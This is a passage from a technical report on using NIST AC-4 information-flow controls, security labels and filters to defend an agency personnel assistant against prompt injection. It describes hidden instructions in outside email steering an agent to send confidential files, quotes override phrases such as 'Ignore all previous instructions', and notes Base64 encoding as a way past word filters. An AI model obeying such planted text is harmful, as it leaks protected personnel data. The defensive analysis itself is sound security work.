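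The case for applying AC-4 is that the harm comes from combining actions that the specialist may properly take one at a time. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the Aim Labs researchers make a similar point about EchoLeak, insisting that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. A flow rule can express that limit, unlike a permission attached to one file or function.

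The agency does not have to pick one control, and NIST lists both AC-3 and AC-6 as related to AC-4. But if the agency addresses hidden instructions only under SI-10, its protection depends on recognizing every malicious email as it arrives. If it relies only on AC-6, it has no protection when the task requires both the file and the email function. If the agency also writes Policy 2 into AC-4, assessors have a rule they can test when the email is about to leave. This also fits David C's main design advice, which is to constrain what the system can do with safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgment, in addition to trying to keep malicious text out.

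### Are the segments in different security domains?

Half of AC-4's 30 active enhancements apply only to transfers between different security domains. Two more, AC-4(20) and AC-4(22), also concern separate domains. An agency that selects any of these needs to know whether a stranger's email and a CUI file in the same context belong to different domains.

NIST's glossary entry for *security domain* collects definitions from several publications. SP 800-53 defines a security domain as a domain that "implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority", and a domain as an environment or context that includes resources and the entities with a right to access them under a common security policy. "Context" here means a setting, not a model's context window.

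Segments do not meet these definitions. A segment is a piece of text, with no policy of its own and no users or programs inside it, and the agency administers the whole context. The email's sender probably belongs to a different domain, because someone else runs the sender's mail system, but the email left that domain when it reached the agency's mail server. If the agency selected AC-4(15), which requires a system to examine transfers for unsanctioned information, the check would apply when the email arrived and when the reply went out, but not when the application copied the email from the office's mailbox into the context.

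A looser definition in the same glossary entry, from NIST's SP 800-160, could lead to a different answer. It defines a security domain as a set of elements, data, resources and functions that share roles, rules for their use or protection needs. A personnel file and an outside email differ in their rules and protection needs, so an agency could place them in different domains. It would then have to explain why it did not use the definition in SP 800-53, which contains AC-4. The Australian government's glossary supports the narrower view, defining a *security domain* as a system or collection of systems under a consistent security policy. That definition does not bind US agencies, but it suggests that security professionals elsewhere also use the term for whole systems.

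An agency that wants the cross-domain enhancements to apply inside its assistant could hold outside email in a subsystem with its own policy, where no program may open personnel files or send mail. Copying text from there into the main assistant's context would then be a transfer between domains. The definition does not prevent one agency from running both domains. Labeling a segment "outside" would not be enough, because the text would still be in the same environment and under the same policy as the rest of the context.

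## What label should an output carry after the model has read several sources?

Software can use a segment's label to decide what the assistant may send, even though the label does not create a security domain. But the assistant sends its own output, which is new text that nobody has labeled. Computer scientists worked out a general rule for this in the 1970s. An output needs a label at least as restrictive as the label of every source that could have affected it.

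### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives a security class, or label, to everything that can hold information, such as a file, a program variable or a user. A policy sets which labels may flow to which. A ⊑ B means information labeled A may flow to a place labeled B, where B is equally or more restrictive. If the two confidentiality labels are public and CUI, then public ⊑ CUI, so the assistant may copy a public notice into a CUI personnel file but may not copy the file into the notice.

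In Denning's model, information flows whenever something with one label affects the value of something with another. This definition is close to the influence reading of AC-4, although Denning leaves out covert channels.

The flow relation must be transitive, meaning that if A may flow to B, and B to C, then A may flow to C. Otherwise a program could make a forbidden transfer in two permitted steps. Transitivity also lets software check an agent that runs for many steps one step at a time, because if every step obeys the rule, so does the whole sequence.

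When a program combines information labeled A and B, the result takes their join, A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Denning shows that nothing stricter would help. If a program may copy both a and b into c, it can already combine them there. For a value computed from n inputs, the rule is that it may flow to a destination b only if

label(a₁) ⊔ label(a₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊑ label(b).

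A finite set of labels with a least restrictive member and a join for every pair forms a lattice. A lattice can have more than two levels. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these record types, and the join of two labels is their union.

The context window's label has to follow its contents, rising as sensitive text enters. An outside recipient's label must stay fixed, because otherwise sending someone CUI would qualify them to receive it. Denning makes the same point about an unclassified user, who could raise his clearance by opening top secret data if his label could change.

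### Biba's integrity ordering

Confidentiality labels do not protect against a hidden instruction in a stranger's email. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of the Biba policy that NIST cites in AC-3(3), orders information by integrity instead. Information may move only to an equal or lower integrity level.

MITRE describes three mandatory policies, which differ in how they treat an untrusted source. Under strict integrity, a trusted program may not read less trusted information, so the assistant could not open the outside email. The low-water mark policy lets the program read the email, but the program's level then drops to the email's level, and it can no longer change anything more trusted. The ring policy lets the program read anything without losing its level, but relies on it to validate what it reads, which nobody can show a language model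 does reliably. For the personnel office, only the low-water mark policy lets the assistant read the email while still enforcing Policy 2.

An agency can combine the confidentiality and integrity orderings by writing each label as a pair and treating "untrusted" as the more restrictive integrity label, so that trusted ⊑ untrusted. Some papers put high integrity at the top instead, which gives the same result. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, follows this second convention, so it takes the join of the confidentiality labels and the meet (the greatest lower bound) of the integrity labels.

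### Calculating the assistant's label

The system prompt and the specialist's request are (public, trusted). The personnel file is (CUI, trusted), and the outside email is (public, untrusted). If the model reads all of them, its output has the label

(public, trusted) ⊔ (CUI, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (CUI, untrusted).

The software joins each half of the label separately, so one CUI source makes the result CUI and one untrusted source makes it untrusted. An email to an outside address requires a label of (public, trusted), because Policy 1 requires contents that are not CUI and Policy 2 requires a trusted cause and recipient. The output is both CUI and untrusted, so it meets neither requirement. The table shows what the assistant could do after reading fewer sources.

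| Read in addition to the prompt and request | Output label | Email to an outside address | Email to a colleague cleared for the file | Draft on the specialist's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (public, trusted) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Personnel file | (CUI, trusted) | Breaks Policy 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outside email | (public, untrusted) | Breaks Policy 2 | Breaks Policy 2 | Allowed |
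| Both | (CUI, untrusted) | Breaks both | Breaks Policy 2 | Allowed |

The assistant can therefore read both documents, compare them and draft an answer, but it cannot send it. If the specialist types the address into a separate field that the model cannot write to, and presses "send" herself, ordinary code can label the recipient (public, trusted), which satisfies Policy 2. Policy 1 still blocks the email because its body is labeled CUI.

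### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning distinguishes two ways for information to move through a program. In an explicit flow, the program copies a value or computes another value from it. In an implicit flow, a value determines whether the program runs a step. After "if a = 0 then b := c", anyone who can see whether b changed learns something about a, even if the program copied nothing. A curt reference letter that hints at a disciplinary case reveals it through an implicit flow.

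Implicit flows are easy to miss because a program can leak information through a step it skips. Denning gives an example from the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that can also be applied to a personnel file. A program starts with two variables, x and y, both false and labeled public. If the file records no disciplinary case, the program sets x to true and labels it CUI. Then, if x is false, the program sets y to true.

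| | x at the end | y at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Case on file | false, public | true, public |
| No case on file | true, CUI | false, public |

In both runs, y reveals whether there is a case on file, but y is labeled public. The software raised a label only when it carried out an assignment, so it missed the leak from the assignment it skipped. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same gap in CaMeL, a defense that tracks labels through code written by a model.

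Denning's remedy is to have a compiler find every variable that a skipped branch could have changed and raise its label anyway. This works for conventional code, but a transformer, the kind of model behind these assistants, has no comparable branches and variables to inspect. Since any earlier token may affect the next one, the safe choice is to apply Denning's rule for n inputs to the entire context and label every output with the join of all the labels in it.

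*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also concludes that, for now, developers can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. This rule is cautious because a token that could affect an output often does not. For example, if the specialist asks which day a deadline falls on after the assistant has read the personnel file, the answer "Tuesday" is labeled CUI even if the file did not affect it.

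### Label creep in a five-step session

These overcautious labels accumulate. Suppose the specialist works through five tasks in one conversation, and the software keeps the whole conversation in the context.

| Step | Task | Context label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the office's opening hours to an outside address that she types | (public, trusted) | Sent |
| 2 | Look up an employee's leave balance in the personnel file | (CUI, trusted) | Answer shown on screen |
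| 3 | Summarize an outside email | (CUI, untrusted) | Summary shown on screen |
| 4 | Send the opening hours again, to the same address | (CUI, untrusted) | Blocked |
| 5 | Save a note that the second notice still has to go out | (CUI, untrusted) | Saved with the same label |

The request in step 4 is as harmless as the one in step 1. If the assistant loads the saved note the next morning, the new session starts with the label (CUI, untrusted), and the specialist cannot use that session to send anything.

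The context's label can only become more restrictive, which is known as label creep. With these four labels, it reaches the most restrictive one after at most two changes. *APPA* (2026), another design for controlling agents, also has session labels that move in only one direction and eventually stop changing. MITRE found the same problem in the low-water mark policy, which it said had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program could lock itself out of the things it needed to change, and the only way to recover was to restart it.

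The equivalent for the personnel assistant is to start a new conversation for each task, which would have allowed step 4. It would not help the assistant answer the outside query from the file, because that task needs both sources at once. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems to study how far better design can reduce label creep. They found that a system's size and the way it allocated tools substantially affected how labels spread. Correlations between some structural features and the loss of usefulness were as strong as 0.96. But design alone could not prevent the loss, which they take as a reason to develop ways of lowering labels.

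### Noninterference

Labels protect information only if they are accurate. A program satisfies noninterference if results with a given label depend only on inputs whose labels are allowed to flow to that label. If two runs have the same visible inputs but different hidden ones, an observer who sees only the visible results should be unable to tell the runs apart. For Policy 1, the hidden input is the personnel file and the observer is an outsider. For Policy 2, the outside email varies between runs, and the results labeled trusted must stay the same.

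The idea dates at least to Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), which describes a way to prove that a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input.

A language model complicates the comparison because its software usually picks tokens at random, according to their probabilities. Two runs with identical inputs can produce different text, so the definition has to compare probabilities. If v stands for the visible inputs, and h₁ and h₂ for two versions of the hidden ones, probabilistic noninterference requires

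P(result | v, h₁) = P(result | v, h₂)

for every visible result. Suppose the assistant's decision to send an email carries a trusted label, but the assistant sends one 2% of the time after reading one version of an outside message and 30% of the time after another. The message is then influencing a decision that should not depend on it, even though a single run of each might look the same.

A program can also leak information by failing to finish. When a label check fails, the assistant stops, and whether it stops can reveal something about the hidden input. Most guarantees allow this limited leak, and computer scientists call such guarantees termination-insensitive.

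### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands prove a termination-insensitive form of probabilistic noninterference for agents. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for the software around a model. It treats the model as a black box that returns each possible response with some probability, given the conversation so far.

A program in the calculus can send the model a message, receive a response, and run code that the model writes. It can also clear the conversation, or fork it by working on a temporary copy and then restoring the original. Every value has a label. The conversation's label is at least as restrictive as the label of every message sent in it, and everything the model returns, including code, takes on the conversation's label.

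The calculus also handles implicit flows by keeping a label for the conditions that led the program to its current step. In one example, a program sends the model an extra message only if a secret value is true. The interpreter stops the program because a public conversation would otherwise depend on the secret.

Forking the conversation can reduce label creep. The assistant could read an outside email in a temporary copy of the conversation, then return to the original, which keeps its old label. But any summary it brings back would still be untrusted, and adding that summary to the original conversation would make the conversation untrusted too.

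The main theorem covers every program in the calculus, including agents that generate and run code. Consider two starting points that look identical to an observer. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the results that the observer can see from each one. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs do not finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities, ω, which also adds up to at most 1, such that

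μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every visible result q.

If every run finishes, the distributions μ and ν must be identical. If some don't, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 4% of runs from one starting point and 2% from the other fail to finish, the distance is at most 0.03. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an assistant that is often stopped by its label checks.

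Garby and colleagues prove the theorem with a second version of the language's rules, which skips any computation once its label becomes too restrictive for the observer to see it. This version gives identical results from both starting points and finishes at least as often as the original, so its probabilities can serve as ω. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and proved that their interpreter matches the calculus.

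The theorem depends on the software around the model, not on the model's ability to resist prompt injection. Developers must label sources correctly and check labels wherever a tool could do harm, and the tracking must cover the whole program. CaMeL ran its retry loop outside the tracked code, so an attacker could learn one bit from whether each attempt was blocked and could recover a secret over many attempts. The result about the interpreter also assumes that responses follow the probabilities in the mathematical model. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they model data sources as part of the program, whereas a real assistant exchanges data with outside systems.

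### Regrading and who may authorize it

Strict noninterference would prevent the personnel office from answering its mail, because a useful reply reveals something from the file and goes to an address that an outsider supplied. The office needs a controlled way to lower a confidentiality label (declassification) or raise an integrity label (endorsement). Regrading labels in this way can be part of complying with AC-4, since the discussion reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings* includes trustworthy regrading as a form of enforcement.

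AC-16(9) is an enhancement to the control on security attributes. Under the text in Aerospace Corporation's *AC-16(9)*, labels may change only through regrading mechanisms that the organization has validated with techniques it specifies. NIST suggests giving these mechanisms a single purpose and limited function, which would make them easier to validate.

Garby and colleagues give an example of such a mechanism. A model reads an untrusted email and picks a category for it from a short fixed list, and the program endorses the category for use in a reply's subject line. With eight categories, an attacker can influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The attacker might get the email misfiled but cannot insert a sentence or an address.

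A second theorem shows that the confidentiality guarantee holds however freely a program uses endorsement. An agency could therefore let the specialist endorse recipients' addresses under Policy 2 without weakening the label tracking that Policy 1 relies on.

Garby and colleagues also tested an agent built in the calculus on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They ran 16 tasks against nine attacks, three times each, with three models. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed them. Without endorsement, the label check blocks this attack, but the agent completes fewer tasks. In runs without attacks, the number completed fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with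 another.

The security result is limited evidence for the labels, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan never called the tool the attacker needed. Those attacks would probably have failed without any labels. The label checks mattered mainly in the other 47 combinations, all from one simulated bank.

In these tests, the model decided what to endorse when it wrote its code, before reading any untrusted data. An attacker's text could not affect that decision, but Garby and colleagues concede that nothing stops a careless model from endorsing too much. Leaving the choice to the model also fits poorly with AC-4's requirement for prior approval. An agency could fix this by approving a short list of label changes in advance and having ordinary code reject any others.

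If the agency also selects AC-3(3), the rule is more explicit. Users and the programs acting for them may not change security attributes or choose the attributes of anything they create. The organization can exempt particular users or programs, but should give them only the privileges they need. Without an exemption, the assistant could not relabel the personnel file or choose labels for its own drafts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that outside content must not be able to expand an agent's permissions, so a claim in the email that an address is verified should not count as an endorsement.

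The personnel office could sensibly give the two decisions to different people. The specialist could endorse the recipient's address, since she knows whom she means to answer. Whoever is responsible for the personnel records could set the conditions for declassifying a draft, such as removing everything the outsider is not entitled to know. Relabeling a draft would not turn the CUI in it into public information, so someone has to check the text itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also warns that people can approve a prompt without understanding it. For the most sensitive releases, the agency could select AC-3(2), which requires two authorized people to approve an action.

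## How can source labels and security attributes be attached to what a model reads?

The rules for combining labels work only if each source already has the correct label. In the personnel assistant, the software has to record that the personnel file is CUI and that a stranger wrote the email, and keep both labels after the two texts enter the context. NIST's requirements for this are spread over several controls and enhancements. None of them is in its moderate baseline, so the agency would have to select them itself.

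### What the labeling controls require

AC-4(1) requires a system to base flow decisions on attributes of the information, its source and its destination. In NIST's example, Secret information may flow to a destination labeled Secret, but Top Secret information may not. An attribute can also be as simple as the source or destination address that a firewall checks. NIST expects the enforcement mechanism to respond to any flow the policy does not explicitly allow, which suggests blocking by default.

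AC-4(6) bases flow decisions on metadata, information that describes other data. NIST asks organizations to consider whether the metadata is correct, whether anyone could change it without permission, and how firmly the system attaches it to the data. For example, a mail gateway might tag an email "internal" by mistake, an outsider might add the tag, or the application might drop it when copying the email into the context.

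AC-4(17) requires a system to identify and authenticate the source and destination of a transfer. The organization chooses whether to identify them by organization, system, application, service or individual. The assistant can identify the specialist by her login and the file store by its service credentials, but it usually cannot establish which person wrote an email from the public. An agency that chose "individual" for every source could not meet its own requirement. Identifying sources and destinations also helps investigators reconstruct an incident.

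AC-4(19) requires metadata filters only for transfers between security domains. It could apply when an email arrives from an outside mail system, and the agency might use it to strip any sensitivity tag the sender set.

AC-16 requires that a system be able to attach security attributes to information in storage, in process or in transmission, and keep them attached. NIST calls this attachment "binding". The organization lists the permitted attributes and values, and the system audits changes. CSF Tools' *AC-16*, an online copy of the control, shows that NIST withdrew AC-4(18), an enhancement on binding, and moved its content to AC-16. An agency that reads only AC-4, which requires the use of labels, will therefore miss the requirement to keep them attached.

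SC-16 extends this to information that systems or components exchange. For example, when the file search returns a passage to the application, the label should travel with it. CSF Tools' *SC-16* lists three enhancements: checking that attributes have not changed in transit, preventing adversaries from falsifying them, and binding them to the information.

### Filling in AC-4(1) for the personnel assistant

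A security plan for the assistant could complete AC-4(1) as follows.

| Blank in AC-4(1) | What the agency could write |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Confidentiality (public or CUI), integrity (trusted or untrusted), and origin (the person or system that supplied the text) |
| Information objects | Each context segment, model output, tool argument and stored note |
| Source objects | System prompt, tool descriptions, specialist's session, personnel files, office mailbox, memory store |
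| Destination objects | Specialist's screen, internal mail, outside mail, web search, memory store, logs |
| Flow policies | Policy 1 (CUI may not go to outside recipients) and Policy 2 (outside text may not cause a send or choose its recipient) |

Tool arguments need their own labels because Policy 2 depends on where the recipient's address came from, regardless of what the rest of the email contains. The origin label lets the agency find and relabel everything from a source that later proves unreliable, though it does not affect which flows these two policies allow.

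The plan should also explain who sets each label and when. It is safest for ordinary code to set the label when it fetches a segment, based on the channel the text came through. Everything from the outside mail gateway would be labeled untrusted, regardless of any claims in the message. The agency would also need to decide how to label tool descriptions from an outside supplier.

### Labels outside the model and markers inside the prompt

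An application can mark an email as untrusted in its own data or in the prompt. If it stores a label in its own data, linked to the email's segment of the context window, the model cannot change the label, and ordinary code can check it before a tool call. In the prompt, the application can put tags around the email and add an instruction not to obey anything between them. The model reads this marker but may still follow instructions in the email.

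NIST makes a similar distinction between labeling, which attaches attributes to data structures inside a system, and marking, which displays them in a form people can read. Marking supports procedures that people follow. A marker in a prompt likewise works only if the language model follows it, and an attacker is trying to influence that model.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model from the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It includes labels and the code that carries and enforces them. If an agency follows this division, the assistant's model may write a note or a draft but may not choose its label.

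*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows how a program can prevent a model from forging a label. In the paper's example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a computer science database. The agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language that checks the type of every value before a program runs. A small library wraps each record it fetches from DBLP in a type called "Trusted", which no other code can create, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. If the model tries to add an entry it invented or copied from a web page, the type check fails and the program doesn't run.

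The personnel office could do the same for recipients' addresses by giving them a type that only the form on the specialist's screen can create. But the guarantee covers the whole application only if developers write all of it, including the code around the model, in such a language.

### Which techniques can support a flow decision?

Delimiters are tags or markers that developers put around untrusted text. Spotlighting changes the text itself, for example by putting an unusual character between its words or by encoding it, so that the text carries a continuous signal of its source. Neither technique requires retraining or forces the model to act on the signal.

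Other techniques train the model. The instruction hierarchy trains it to give the system prompt priority over the user's request, and the request priority over text from tools. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only in the part of the input reserved for them. Its software puts the prompt and the data in separate sections and removes anything in the data that imitates the section markers. An agency could test that removal, which is ordinary code, but only training keeps the model from following instructions in the data. An agency that rents a model usually cannot add StruQ, because it needs a specially trained model.

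*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that combines labels stored outside the model with checks on the wording of the text. The gateway receives each request before the model does and stores every segment with a role, a priority, a provenance label and other metadata. System text has the highest priority, followed by the developer's text, the user's text and retrieved documents. The gateway then searches the lower-priority segments for suspicious phrases, removes text that impersonates a privileged role, and blocks requests in which a forbidden phrase appears below a higher-priority segment.

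In a test, the gateway blocked all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. This is weak evidence that it would stop a real attacker, because Alam and colleagues wrote the test set themselves, and the sample attack they print contains "Ignore all previous instructions", which nearly matches a phrase on their block list. They acknowledge that the set is small and lacks variety. A polite request to send a file to a new address might contain no phrase on the list. The list also includes "disregard all above", which a member of the public might innocently write to correct an earlier paragraph.

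PCFI's provenance labels are still useful, because software outside the model assigns them and an agency could check them again before a tool call. PCFI itself covers only the model's input, so for Policies 1 and 2 the agency would need to carry the labels forward to the output and compare them with the destination's. The other techniques can reduce how often an attack reaches that comparison, but they cannot replace it. The training-based techniques are the strongest candidates for doing more than that, so it matters how well models trained this way resist attacks.

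### Testing resistance with AgentDojo

Many tests of whether agents resist planted instructions use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was built for agents that run tools over untrusted data. It simulates settings such as an office workspace and a travel booking service, with 97 realistic tasks. In a typical test, the user makes an ordinary request, and one of the tools the agent calls returns data containing an attacker's instruction. The tester then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are needed because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

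Researchers can add tasks, defenses and attacks to AgentDojo. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark for a common testing toolkit, the US AI Safety Institute extended it for a joint exercise with its UK counterpart. But most developers of defenses use only the attacks that come with the benchmark, a criticism that *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) makes of nearly all the defenses it reviews. Fixed attacks had mostly stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, so a low success rate for these attacks is now little evidence that a defense would stop an attacker who rewrites the message after each failure.

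### How well current models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition whose organizers included staff from several AI companies and from the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants wrote the attacks and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's answer to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

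These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Successes in the competition did accumulate at a roughly steady rate. But participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, information an outsider writing to the personnel office normally would not have.

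The competition tested models from 2025, and newer ones resist those attacks better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time when testers replay attacks from the competition. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, which was trained against an automated attacker, was more robust in every evaluation than the company's earlier models, including GPT-5.1, which had instruction-hierarchy training but was not trained against the automated attacker.

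Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested seven models with an automated attacker that learned from its failures. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker controlled part of a tool result and tried to trigger a specific, unrelated tool call. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
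|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The rates probably overstate the danger to a deployed assistant. The unwanted tool calls were harmless, and a model might have refused an obviously damaging one. The Gemini models also ran without Google's external defenses, and the attacker received a score after each attempt. But a good rate can quickly become outdated. When the attacker ran on any of the three Gemini Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. The number of scenarios in which it held out fell to 87 only because the attacker improved.

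*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, found that more capable models were not necessarily more robust and that models rarely refused explicitly. Hardening the instructions in the prompt was the most effective single defense it tested, but its effect on ordinary task performance varied.

NIST does not require perfection, and it leaves the agency to judge how far it can trust a filtering component. The filters an agency already uses on email also make mistakes. But a model's failure rate depends on who is attacking it, so it is hard to treat the model as enforcement even if that rate is very low. Comparing two labels gives the same result however the attacker words the email, as long as the labels are right. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift in recent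 research toward enforcing security outside the model for this reason.

### How labels get lost or become wrong

Moving the decision outside the model gives attackers a reason to target the labels, and ordinary software can lose them without any attack. Retrieval systems usually split long documents into short passages and index each one separately. If a personnel file has its CUI marking only on the cover page, a passage from page six will enter the context without it. The indexing software should read the label before splitting the file and store a copy of the label with every passage. This labels some harmless passages CUI, such as a blank leave form, but the alternative is to rely on a search for sensitive wording.

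Combining passages can also give the result too low a label. In its discussion of AC-16(1), which covers updating attributes as a system creates and combines information, NIST warns that a collection may have different characteristics from its parts. For example, an employee's work site, shift and leave dates might each be public but together reveal when her home is empty. Under the standard rule for combining labels, the result would be public because each part is, so the agency needs a separate rule for combinations it considers sensitive.

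A single tool result can also contain text by several authors. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the tool results in many scenarios came from an apparently legitimate service, and the attacker controlled only one field, such as a message or a review. A personnel file can contain a letter from a former employer. If the assistant labels everything from the records system as trusted, it will treat the letter as though someone at the agency wrote it. The calculation in the previous section labeled the file (CUI, trusted), which is correct only if people at the agency wrote all of it.

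Some content will have no label, perhaps because it came from an old archive or a newly added tool. The safe default is to label it (CUI, untrusted). The specialist could still read the text and draft from it, but the assistant could not send anything based on it until an authorized person had checked and labeled it. Treating a missing label as "public" or "trusted" would let an attacker escape the rules by getting the label removed.

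Forged metadata is harder to notice because the label is present and looks normal. An outsider can type "internal" in a subject line or set a document's sensitivity property to "public". The application should ignore such claims and use what its own systems observed, such as which gateway delivered the message. Where a label has to travel between components, a digital signature can show which component issued it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show that the label is correct, so if the mail gateway wrongly marks a stranger's email as trusted and signs the result, later signature checks will still pass.

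Like any other output, a summary needs the label of the context that produced it, whether software saves it to memory or uses it to replace earlier messages in a long conversation. If the memory store has no place for a label, later sessions will load the summary without one. PCFI does not address this, since Alam and colleagues designed it for single requests and exclude memory that attackers corrupt over several turns.

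### Labels for messages, fields and tokens

The agency also has to decide how much text each label covers. One label per message is the easiest to implement, because the application already assembles the context from separate segments. But if a mailbox search returns nine emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, all ten get the same label. To be safe, that label has to be "untrusted", so the assistant can no longer act on the colleagues' emails.

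Labeling each field separates parts that come from different sources. In an email record, the agency's own gateway supplies the time of arrival, while the sender supplies the subject and body. AC-4(13) similarly requires systems to break information into policy-relevant parts, such as source, classification and attachments, before transferring it between security domains. The agency could use the same method inside the assistant, though AC-4(13) would not require it there.

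Field labels are most useful when ordinary code can move a field without passing it through the model. Suppose the specialist asks the assistant to notify a colleague about an outside email. The colleague's address keeps its trusted label if code copies it from the staff directory into the recipient field, but it takes on the label of the whole context if the model writes it into the tool call. Zhou and colleagues' bibliography agent has the same limit. It can put a DBLP record into a prompt as text, but the text the model returns no longer has the "Trusted" type.

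Labeling individual tokens would record the sources of the context most precisely, since the software knows which segment each token came from. These labels add little once the model produces output, because under the cautious rule the output gets the combined label of everything in the context. For the personnel office, putting the recipient's address in a separate field would do more to enforce Policy 2 than labeling every word of the email.

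## Can content filters meet the filtering enhancements?

A content filter inspects text and decides whether to let it through, whereas a label records where the text came from. Agencies already use filters to handle spam and infected attachments. More than half of AC-4's active enhancements concern filters, and an agency can meet most of their wording with ordinary software. Meeting the wording might not protect the personnel assistant, however, because a planted instruction can pass any check on format.

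### What the enhancements require

AC-4(8) is the most general of these enhancements. The organization names its filters and the flows they apply to, and the system must use the filters as a basis for its flow decisions. NIST's examples include checks on structure, such as file length and data type, and on content, such as specific words, permitted values and hidden material. The text does not exclude trained models, so an organization could name one as a filter.

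AC-4(8) also requires the system to block, strip, modify or quarantine data after a "filter processing failure". This phrase could mean that the filter crashed or that the data failed its check. NIST separates the two in its discussion of AC-4(29), so the agency should specify an action for each. If a detector times out, for example, the system could quarantine the email until the detector is running again.

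AC-4(5) limits the embedding of data inside other data, such as a document in a compressed archive. NIST advises organizations to prohibit more levels of embedding than their inspection tools can handle. The assistant's limit should also depend on what the model can read. If the model can read text in a picture inside a PDF but the scanner cannot, the picture should not enter the context.

AC-4(4), (5) and (8) can apply to any flow. The enhancements in the table apply only to transfers between security domains. Under SP 800-53's definition of a security domain, the agency could apply them when an outside email reaches its mail server.

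| Enhancement | Requirement | Effect on an outside email |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(12) | Validate the data's type, using more than its filename | Stops a program disguised as a document but passes a planted instruction as valid text |
| AC-4(13) | Break information into parts that matter to the policy | Separates the sender's address, the body and the attachments |
| AC-4(14) | Accept only fully enumerated formats | Can replace free text with fixed fields |
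| AC-4(15) | Look for unsanctioned information and prohibit its transfer | Works only if the filter recognizes the instruction |
| AC-4(24) | Parse data into an internal format and regenerate it | Can remove hidden text but leaves visible sentences |
| AC-4(25) | Sanitize data to minimize malicious content or leaks | Reduces the number of attacks that arrive |
| AC-4(27) and (30) | Use independent filters and multiple processes | Makes a single software fault less likely to let an email through |
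| AC-4(28), (29), (31) and (32) | Run filters in a line, in order and without errors, and hold back failed content | Ensures that each filter checks the email |

NIST considers converting data to a normalized form (AC-4(24)) one of the most effective ways to stop attacks. That is plausible for attacks that depend on a malformed file. In the personnel office, regenerating each email as plain visible text would remove an instruction that the attacker had hidden from human readers, but the same instruction written as an ordinary sentence would come through unchanged.

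AC-4(15) sets a stricter standard than AC-4(25). If the agency filled the blank in AC-4(15) with "instructions addressed to the assistant", the system would have to prohibit their transfer, and a detector that misses some would not meet the requirement. AC-4(25) requires only that the system "minimize" the delivery of malicious content, which an imperfect detector could plausibly do. NIST's discussion of AC-4(25) does little to clarify whether such a detector would be enough, because it describes sanitization as destroying data on storage devices or paper.

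### Encoded and reworded text

AC-4(4) keeps encrypted information from bypassing flow controls. NIST extends the term "encryption" to encoded data that the filtering mechanism does not recognize. This matters because a language model can sometimes read text that a filter cannot. Base64, for example, represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that searches for words would miss any that are encoded this way, but many models can decode them.

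If the agency selected AC-4(4), it could decode a fixed list of encodings and block anything else its software cannot identify as ordinary writing. This would also block some legitimate mail, such as messages with unusual attachments.

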